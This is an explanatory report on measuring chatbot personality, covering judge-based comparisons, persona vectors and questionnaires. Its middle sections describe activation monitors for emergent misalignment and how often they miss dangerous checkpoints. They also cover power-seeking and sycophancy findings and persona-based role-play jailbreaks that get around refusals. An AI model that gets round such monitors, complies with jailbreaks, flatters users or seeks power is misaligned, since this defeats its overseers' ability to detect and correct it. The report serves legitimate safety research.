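Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. The order of the responses is random for the judge, so guessing would produce agreement half the time, and the formulas are:

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

relevance = pairs with a clear pick / all pairs

strength = kappa × relevance

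Suppose a company compares a new chatbot with its old one on 500 prompts for the trait "more verbose". The judge makes a clear pick in 400 pairs and chooses the new chatbot in 300 of them. Agreement is 300/400 = 0.75, so kappa is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Relevance is 400/500 = 0.8, and strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A quicker way to calculate strength is to subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divide by the total number of pairs, which here gives (300 − 100)/500 = 0.4. Strength ranges from −1 to 1. Unlike the Elo scores in the previous section, it has no fixed average, so one trait can rise without lowering the others.

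Strength depends on how many pairs differ, not on how large each difference is. A response ten words longer can count as much as one a thousand words longer. The new chatbot would also score 0.4 if the judge found a difference in only 200 pairs and chose the new chatbot every time.

Multiplying by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the results. In 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the judge identified one response as more offensive in only 70. People mostly preferred the more offensive response in those pairs, which gave the trait the highest kappa of any, 0.74, but its strength was only 0.005 because it was relevant to so few pairs.

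The strength measure is sensible for describing a typical conversation, but it can hide rare behavior that matters a great deal. If the new chatbot suggested something illegal in 5 of its 500 answers and the old one never did, the strength would be 0.01. The difference would also fail the significance test, which Findeis and colleagues make stricter as they test more traits and models. With 40 traits and three models, the threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. To pass, a trait has to appear in at least 12 pairs, all pointing the same way, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.5^12, or about 0.0002.

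### What human raters reward

The Chatbot Arena sample consists of English conversations from June to August 2024. Voters favored responses with more structured formatting (a strength of 0.17), more verbosity (0.16), more factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confidence (0.10). They tended to reject responses that were more concise (−0.09), more avoidant (−0.07) or more open about their limits (−0.05).

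These tendencies are modest. The judge could nearly always identify the more verbose response, and voters chose that response about 58 percent of the time. Refusals had a strength of −0.05 because the two responses differed on refusal in just 7 percent of pairs. In those pairs, voters chose the refusal about one time in eight.

These results don't establish why people voted as they did. Someone who wants a complete answer will often choose the longer one without caring about length. Preferences also vary with the task. In the first version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues found that voters favored concise responses for professional emails (0.10) but not for résumés and cover letters (−0.06) or songs (−0.12).

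MultiPref, a second dataset, has 10,000 pairs, each with votes from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers split each human group's votes into two samples.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
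| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

The two samples from each group differ by no more than 0.02, so the measurements are stable. All three groups reward the same traits, but the experts do so least and GPT-4 Turbo most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI raters may follow simpler rules. That is plausible, but the experts could also have found the choices harder and voted more randomly, which would shrink every strength and produce the same pattern.

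Raters differ in how much they value tone. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics, people rewarded politeness (strength 0.15) and ethical considerations (0.13), while in the Arena sample both strengths were about zero.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, Chatbot Arena was ranking a different, experimental version, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. The experimental version is no longer accessible, but the Arena team published a set of its responses. Feedback Forensics collects the public version's responses to the same prompts and compares each pair of responses.

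| The Arena version, compared with the public one | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| More casual | 0.83 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

These numbers are close to the maximum. A strength of 0.97 means the judge found the Arena version more verbose in at least 97 percent of pairs. Anyone who chose the public model because of the Arena version's ranking got a model with a very different style.

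The Arena version's length and formatting fit what Arena voters favored in 2024, but those voters barely favored enthusiasm (0.03) or compliments (0.02) and slightly disfavored personal pronouns (−0.01). The comparison shows that the two versions differed, but it doesn't show why Meta made them different or how much the style affected the ranking.

It also shows how much the wording of an entry matters. "Verbose" and "concise" are opposites, yet their strengths here are 0.97 and −0.75. In the 2024 Arena sample, the judge clearly picked one response as "more verbose" in 96 percent of pairs but one as "more concise" in only 47 percent, so it evidently doesn't take "concise" to mean simply "shorter".

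### A year of Claude, GPT and Gemini

To track changes over about a year, the researchers gave ten models 500 prompts from the Arena data and compared each response with one from GPT-4o. A positive number means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did.

| Model | Bold and italics | Verbose | Compliments the question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
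| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.43 | −0.58 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

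After Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's models stopped complimenting users on their questions but kept their formatting. Claude's formatting gradually became heavier. The sharpest change was between OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, which used heavier formatting than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 Chat, which used much lighter formatting and gave far shorter answers.

For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family, then averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for the three newer GPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the GPT models were released closer together. This supports users' complaints that ChatGPT's personality keeps changing. The average depends on which traits are listed, however, and eight of the 40 concern format, where the GPT models changed most.

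In the 144-word test, Krishna and colleagues found that "structured" rose from ninth place for GPT-4o to first for GPT-5.1. But in ordinary answers, GPT-5.1 Chat used much less structured formatting than GPT-4o, with a strength of −0.63. The two studies used different variants of GPT-5.1, and "structured" can describe an argument as well as a layout. Still, a reader who took the Elo ranking as a description of everyday answers would have wrongly expected more headings and lists.

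### How reliable the judge is

All these results come from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check it, two members of the team labeled 101 Arena pairs for ten of the traits without seeing the judge's picks. When the judge and the people both marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same response 88 percent of the time on average. The two people agreed with each other equally often.

Agreement on whether a trait applied at all was lower, at 80 percent between the judge and the people and 82 percent between the two people. Some of this agreement is due to chance. For politeness, the two people agreed 78 percent of the time but would have agreed nearly as often by chance, so kappa was only 0.09.

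The judge did worst on factual correctness. It chose the same response as the people in 64 percent of cases, while the people agreed with each other in 90 percent. The responses it picked as more correct also tended to be the ones it rated more verbose, structured and confident. The evidence that Arena voters reward correct answers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they reward long ones.

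The check is also limited because both labelers worked on the project and covered only a quarter of the list. Of the ten traits they labeled, only "ends with a follow-up question" came from the engagement and sycophancy category, so the study did not compare the judge's picks for flattery or excessive agreement with human ones.

A Gemini judge might also favor Gemini models. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same 4,971 comparisons and calculated how much each model's strengths differed between the two judges. GPT models belong to neither judge's family, so their average difference served as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge lowered the strengths of Gemini models by 0.025 on average and raised those of Claude models by 0.016.

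Those averages are small partly because positive and negative shifts cancel out. The typical absolute shift on a single trait was 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models, and the largest was 0.54. Findeis and colleagues can't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or understands some traits differently. They recommend using a second judge from another family before relying on a difference in one trait.

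The two judges agree well on the traits in the table of ten models, where their scores never differ by more than 0.24. They agree less on tone. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while the Claude judge rated it less polite (−0.22). For casual language in GPT-5.1 Chat, the two strengths were 0.03 and 0.63. An earlier version of the paper's main chart included casual language, but the researchers replaced it with ethical considerations, on which the judges agreed more closely.

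### What the forty traits cover

Findeis and colleagues point out that Big Five tests, including versions adapted for language models, do not cover verbosity, formatting, follow-up questions or refusal. Several of the largest changes in the GPT models were in traits like these. Findeis adds that the toolkit never prompts a model to describe itself and doesn't convert the behavior it measures into broader concepts such as agreeableness. Readers can therefore easily check the results against the responses, but they have to decide what the results imply about character.

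The list has much less on values and dispositions. None of the 40 entries corresponds directly to curiosity, open-mindedness or thoughtfulness, the traits that Anthropic encouraged in Claude 3. It has no entry for deception, manipulation or arrogance, and it covers honesty only indirectly, through factual correctness and admitting uncertainty. If the chatbot in this report's opening example began to invent sources, the clearest sign might be a higher score for "includes more references to other sources", which looks like an improvement. The list also has no entry for odd fixations, such as OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioning goblins.

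Even a listed trait can go unmeasured if the prompts don't bring it out. The researchers filtered the 500 prompts for quality and removed offensive content. Findeis reports that in an earlier comparison of six models, five of the six safety traits distinguished the two responses in at most 3 percent of pairs. The trait "Agrees with user even if factually incorrect" did so in 1 or 2 percent. Its strength was close to zero for every model, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally willing to contradict a user, since few of the prompts gave them a reason to. Prompts containing false claims would test that trait much better, with no change to the list.

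## Trait lists measured inside the model: 53 traits and 240 traits

The 144-word test and Feedback Forensics both score what a model writes. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also read its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for turning a description of a trait into a direction in the space of those numbers, and applies it to seven traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic, humorous, optimistic and impolite. In 2026, two other groups applied the method to much longer lists, one of 53 traits and one of 240.

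### How to make a persona vector

1. Researchers write pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite. For "impolite", the first might tell the model to be harsh and the second to stay respectful.
2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions. The questions leave room for the trait without naming it, such as what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet.
3. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't follow the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, keeps a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
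4. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all answers of the same kind, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

v = mean of h over answers that show the trait − mean of h over answers that don't

Here *h* is the average activation for one answer. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the subtraction yields a meaningful direction only if the answers have passed the filter.

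To see how far a model leans towards the trait, researchers project its activations onto the vector:

reading = (h · v) / length of v

Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of thousands. If sarcastic answers average (5, 2) and sincere ones average (2, −2), the sarcasm vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A model whose ordinary answers average (1, 1) has a reading of (3 × 1 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.4. If fine-tuning moves that average to (2, 3), the reading rises to 3.6, so the model has moved towards sarcasm. If fine-tuning moves it to (5, −2) instead, the reading stays at 1.4 even though the average has moved more than twice as far, because the reading measures only movement along the vector.

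Researchers can check the vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations. If the answers become more sarcastic, the vector is probably related to sarcasm.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen's group showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts this training produces. Later studies have measured how often this kind of monitoring goes wrong.

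In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven readings, then tested it on 468 checkpoints (saved copies) from training runs on new datasets. They classed the 217 checkpoints with more than 6 percent misaligned answers as dangerous.

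The seven-trait monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. A single "evil" vector, built using the approach of Chen's group, missed 3.7 percent but wrongly flagged 25.5 percent. Most of the seven-trait monitor's advantage came from using a random forest. With the linear method used for the "evil" vector, it missed 16.6 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1 percent of the safe ones.

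The choice of traits mattered even more. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test with seven style directions: verbosity, formality, technicality, humor, concreteness, warmth and creativity. This monitor missed 36.9 percent of the dangerous checkpoints, only somewhat better than the 43.9 percent missed with random directions. A model can therefore become dangerous without moving distinctively along a list of style traits.

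The low error rates apply only to conditions close to those used for fitting. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers refitted it on data from that model, it missed 16.4 percent. It also gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the misbehavior crossed the threshold.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used the same seven directions on Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The behavioral test measured how often the model declined chances to expand its own resources or role. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points.

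| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking reading, as % of its full shift | Change in behavior, reasoning off | Change in behavior, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49 | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71 | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94 | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100 | −42.9 | −12.1 |

At 75 percent harmful data, a behavioral test with reasoning on would have found no change, while the internal reading had moved most of the way. The reading closely matches the model's behavior with reasoning off, but Kaplan also took the readings with reasoning off. The comparison therefore shows that the reasoning setting matters as much as whether one looks inside the model.

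The readings were also, in Kaplan's words, "sensitive but not specific." Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did. The model's behavior did not become more self-interested, so a developer who looked only at the reading would have raised a false alarm.

Research on other models suggests a reason. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of one Qwen model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. The shifts produced by fine-tuning shared a common component, which made up about half the length of each. Any persona vector that overlaps with that component will register almost any fine-tuning.

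The study also found that versions with opposite behavior had not moved in opposite directions. In *PERSONA* (2026), however, vectors made from instructions to show opposite traits point in strongly opposed directions. Acting out a trait on request may change a model's activations differently than acquiring it through training, but the two studies used different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

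### The 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to map which traits a model already shows and which it can be pushed towards. The 53 traits come from four domains: a clinician's manner, general style and disposition, elementary teaching, and work as an agent. The general domain combines the seven traits from Chen's group, the Big Five, and seven others such as "angry", "hyperbolic" and "loquacious".

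The researchers chose traits so that each domain mixed desirable and undesirable behavior, each trait had a basis in published research, and traits within a domain were conceptually distinct, though not necessarily independent. The list was therefore not limited to quirks that users had noticed, and it covers matters that the earlier inventories handled badly. Its entry for "hallucinating" includes making up sources, so it covers the change in the report's opening example. The list also includes "curious" and "ethical".

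For each trait, a judge scored the model's answers without steering (the baseline) and with steering at several strengths. The gain is the rise in score from no steering to the greatest strength, averaged over the layers tested. Two cut-offs then determine the label:

- **Natural:** the baseline is at least 70 and the gain at most 10.
- **Steerable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
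- **Intractable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain at most 10, or the procedure gives no usable vector.

A trait that rises from 30 to 55 is steerable, one that rises from 30 to 35 is intractable, and one that rises from 85 to 88 is natural. Zeng and colleagues applied the scheme to Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

| Domain | Traits | Examples | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
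|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | Empathy, premature reassurance, over-pathologizing | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | Sycophantic, sarcastic, neuroticism | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | Patient, gentle, creative or playful | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | Resourceful, curious, ethical | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

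The total for gpt-oss-20b is 52 because the standard procedure gave no vector for "evil" in that model.

The labels are coarse. "Optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the three definitions, but the researchers treat it as steerable. Moving the cut-off for the gain to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model. Averaging over layers also means that a vector with a strong effect at only one layer could be labelled "intractable".

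Steering raised exaggerated and undesirable styles the most. It raised the score for "hyperbolic" by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, while most of the traits of a good assistant barely changed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on deviations from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults. The scale makes small gains likely for traits that already score high, since a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points. Steering can also reduce the trait it targets, as when the vector for "humorous" made gpt-oss-20b's answers 27 points less humorous on average.

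A shortcut that doesn't use the vectors reproduces most of the trait labels. The researchers scored a model's ordinary answers to 20 to 40 questions and called a trait natural if its score reached 70, intractable if the model refused to show it, and steerable otherwise. This gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The full procedure took up to about 13 hours of computing per trait, while judging responses takes far less computing and gives nearly the same answer about what a model is like by default.

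A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models: empathy, rupture recognition (noticing strain in the relationship), emotional containment, accountability, epistemic humility and trustworthiness. The seventh was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation and which neither model showed strongly by default. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural, so the models' defaults matched the psychologist's view on 16 of the 17 traits.

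Six traits picked at random from the 17 would all be among the psychologist's seven about once in 1,800 tries, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But it is weaker evidence of good clinical conduct than it sounds. Names such as "premature reassurance", "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing" imply that the trait is bad, so a judge may be less likely to apply them to a response that seems kind. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. The researchers compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini on only three traits, none of them clinical.

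The uniform result for the agentic traits needs similar caution. The questions describe a situation, such as a colleague suggesting that a side effect be left out of a customer guide, and ask what the model would do. The model answers without carrying out the task, so a high score for "ethical" is closer to a self-report than to a record of behavior.

### The 240 traits and the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where a chatbot's default character lies among all the characters it could play. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with a list of 275 roles (such as "editor", "jester" and "ghost") and a list of 240 traits. They developed both lists iteratively with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, aiming for a wide range. The trait list reflects what Claude suggested and what the researchers kept, since they didn't base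 their choices on a dictionary, survey or set of criteria. It includes ordinary words like "calm" and "bitter" alongside "structuralist", "materialist" and "closure-seeking".

Claude also wrote five pairs of instructions for each trait. The researchers kept a trait if at least ten pairs of answers differed by 50 points or more on the judge's scale. With five pairs of instructions and 240 questions, each trait had at least 1,200 pairs of answers, so it could pass even if fewer than 1 percent of them differed by that much. The analysis had 240 components for Qwen and Llama and 239 for Gemma, which suggests that the rule removed only one trait, and only for Gemma.

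In a principal component analysis of the trait vectors, four components accounted for 70 percent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. Lu and colleagues named the first three components by looking at the traits at either end of each.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Regulated to reactive | Regulated to reactive | Agreeable to antagonistic |
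| Second | Understated to expansive | Analytical to intuitive | Analytical to intuitive |
| Third | Flexible to imposing | Accessible to erudite | Accessible to erudite |

The first component was similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.81 between the models' patterns of traits. It had "conscientious" and "calm" or "diplomatic" at one end, and "mercurial", "edgy" or "petty" at the other. This resembles the general likeability that emerges when people rate a mix of acquaintances they like and dislike. Seven traits might not do as well as 240 despite the small number of components, because averaging over many answers removes most of the variation between them, and a list with many near-synonyms will always reduce to a few dimensions.

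To locate the default character, the researchers asked the models the same questions, had them answer as themselves, and recorded their activations. They then compared the average activation with each trait vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Model | Traits closest to the default assistant | Traits furthest from it |
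|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

"Generous" is the only word among the closest traits of two models, and no word appears for all three. The models share a broad contrast between steady and unruly characters, but their defaults differ in detail. A default that lies close to a trait's vector doesn't show that the model has that trait. For example, the vector for "transparent" points from answers written to seem guarded towards answers written to seem open, so a model that has learned to sound open may lie near it even if it isn't candid.

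The Assistant Axis is computed from the roles, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles that the model fully plays. Roles such as "consultant" and "reviewer" are towards the assistant's end, and "ghost", "bard" and "hermit" are towards the other. In Qwen, the traits towards the assistant's end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and those towards the other end include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic".

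A model's position on the axis can change within a conversation. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. The further a model was from the assistant's end, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis in Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a persona to get around a model's refusals. The models' scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

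However, a single number cannot distinguish between different ways of differing from the default. Lu and colleagues found "angel" and "demon" at about the same distance from the assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis is also less reliable outside English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares vectors for the assistant's character across languages and reports an average cosine similarity with the English vector of 0.92 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 for those with little.

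### Traits that a model will not or cannot show

Unlike the questionnaires and word lists in earlier sections, both inventories are biased toward traits the model will express. To make a vector for a trait, researchers need answers that show it. If the model refuses to produce them, or produces too few, researchers can't compute the first average in the formula, and the trait either drops out of the inventory or stays on it without a measurement.

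Refusal affects some traits far more than others, because safety training teaches models not to be cruel, deceptive or greedy but doesn't stop them from being hyperbolic. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because Llama's refusals left few usable examples and partly because the judge misread subtle ones. In *PERSONA*, "self-interested" hardly appeared in a model's answers even under strong steering.

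The researchers in the Llama study solved both problems by generating five answers for each combination of question and instructions and using a stronger judge. But a vector built this way depends on the answers the model didn't refuse to give, which may be milder or odder than typical cases of the trait. The vector may also reflect the difference between refusing and complying. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal.

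The extraction procedure can miss a trait's direction when the model is unable to express the trait, just as it can when the model refuses to. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The earliest usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so the procedure would have missed any direction that already existed. After that, vectors from checkpoints that seldom showed a trait could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. How readily a model shows a trait is therefore a poor guide to how well its activations represent it.

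The filter removed at most one of the 240 traits. It removed more of the same group's role vectors. Each of the 275 roles could yield two vectors, one for full role-play and one for answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Of the 550 possible vectors, 463 remained in Qwen and 377 in Llama. For traits, Claude and the researchers had already done most of the selection when they drew up the list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set of characters is probably incomplete and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona.

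Fine-tuning can quickly bring out a trait that a model wouldn't show even when told to, so the gap can matter even if the trait may not have been part of the model's character when it was tested. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, training on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. A developer who made the vectors from the original, well-behaved model would have the weakest measurements, or none, for the traits that its safety training had held back. Those traits would be the most likely to appear if later training weakened that restraint.

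Vectors for other traits may still register such a change. Nghiem and colleagues matched the full monitor's decisions with just three of its seven directions (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility), none of which is named for a particular kind of harm. They also didn't need the model to act out a trait. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a refusal could not remove an example. Researchers can use this method to measure power-seeking in a model that would never act it out, but the direction then represents the model's response to an instruction to seek power. Kaplan's false alarm came from a vector of this kind.

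## Questionnaires for people and questionnaires written for models

Persona vectors work only on models with public weights, but anyone who can send a model a question can give it a questionnaire. Researchers began with questionnaires written for people because psychologists had already spent decades testing them. Using these on models assumes that the traits that distinguish people also distinguish models, and that a model's description of itself matches its behavior.

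### Big Five tests for language models

Early studies gave models personality questionnaires without checking whether the scores meant anything. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) turned the practice into a formal procedure and applied it to 18 models. The researchers used two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). A typical item is "I value cooperation over competition", which the model rates from 1 to 5. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the five ratings, and presented each item separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

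The researchers needed many different scores from each model to calculate correlations, so they varied the wording and added short biographies, producing 1,250 versions of each test. One biography mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, and the researchers instructed the model to answer in a way that matches it.

The researchers then checked reliability (whether items about the same trait get consistent answers) and validity (whether the score measures the intended trait). For validity, they tested whether the two questionnaires agreed and whether the scores correlated with 11 other psychological tests as they do in people. Reliability and validity were both better in larger and instruction-tuned models. Adding trait adjectives to the prompt shifted the scores and changed the social media posts the models wrote.

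This procedure mostly measures how coherently a model can play 50 different people. A model could pass by learning that talkative people tend to enjoy parties, whatever its own character. The 11 other tests don't rule this out, because the model answered those in character too. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that a model may give consistent answers about agreeableness without behaving agreeably in other tasks.

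### TRAIT: 8,000 everyday dilemmas

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) found that models often refuse to answer human questionnaires or change their answers when the order of the options changes. They built a replacement called TRAIT, which covers the Big Five and three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

1. They started with 71 items from two human questionnaires, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable."
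2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones.
3. For each description, GPT-4 wrote five situations based on a large database of everyday events. In one, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do.
4. Each situation became a multiple-choice question with two answers typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

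Two psychologists checked 200 of the answers and identified the intended level 97.5 percent of the time. The table compares the average results of eight models on the Big Five part of TRAIT and on the BFI.

| Problem | BFI | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when the model writes its own answer | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Refusals in multiple choice | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers that depend on the order of the options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
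| Answers that depend on the instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Answers that change when the question is paraphrased | 22.9% | 24.5% |

TRAIT nearly eliminates refusals, but a third of the answers still depend on the order of the options, and paraphrasing affects them as much as before. Answers also vary with the situation, so an agreeableness score from TRAIT is an average over very mixed choices. The models split their five answers three to two for 52 percent of the agreeableness descriptions, while random choices would produce such a split 62.5 percent of the time. Answers on narcissism were much steadier, with all five the same for 61 percent of descriptions.

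The questions also concern what a user should do. If a model recommends inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, the answer may reflect sociability or just a judgment that company would do the user good.

Researchers now use TRAIT to measure the effects of fine-tuning. *Persona Cartography* (2026) used a modified version of Open Character Training to raise or lower one Big Five trait at a time in six open models. TRAIT scores for the targeted trait moved in the intended direction, but scores for other traits moved as well. A calibrated judge also scored responses from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the other five, TRAIT scores were the main evidence that the targeted trait had changed.

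That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training also taught the models to describe themselves as high or low in the trait. A higher extraversion score could mean that a model had learned to call itself extraverted, whether or not it behaved differently. The team also points out that training that makes a model long-winded may stop it from answering with a single letter.

### Self-reports and behavior in the same models

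Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation. They then compared the answers with behavior in tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties.
- **Social bias:** it matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
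- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions and states its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it switches to the user's side.

The researchers ran each test 27 times per model, using three system prompts, three temperature settings (which control randomness) and three repeats. They used research on people to predict the direction of the association between each trait and task. About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82 percent, was clearly better than chance.

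The self-reports may still carry some information despite these figures. Chance alone would make about 5 percent of the associations significant, and a stable association could help predict behavior even if it ran in the opposite direction from the human one. The design also makes a weak result more likely. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, and they had found that instruction tuning makes self-reports steadier, which leaves less variation to analyze. Their analysis tested whether a model behaves differently on the runs where it describes itself differently, and a questionnaire could fail that test but still rank different models correctly.

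A second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). Similar prompts did change the social media posts in the earlier study, so a persona prompt may change a model's tone more easily than its decisions.

The two kinds of questionnaire also give different results on the effects of training. Lee and colleagues, using TRAIT, found that alignment tuning lowers openness and extraversion. Han and colleagues, using the BFI, found that instruction-tuned models score higher on openness than their base versions and about the same on extraversion. The studies used different sets of models, which may explain some of the disagreement. TRAIT's Big Five questions derive from the BFI, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee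 that two tests will show a change in the same direction.

### Three hundred items about chatbots

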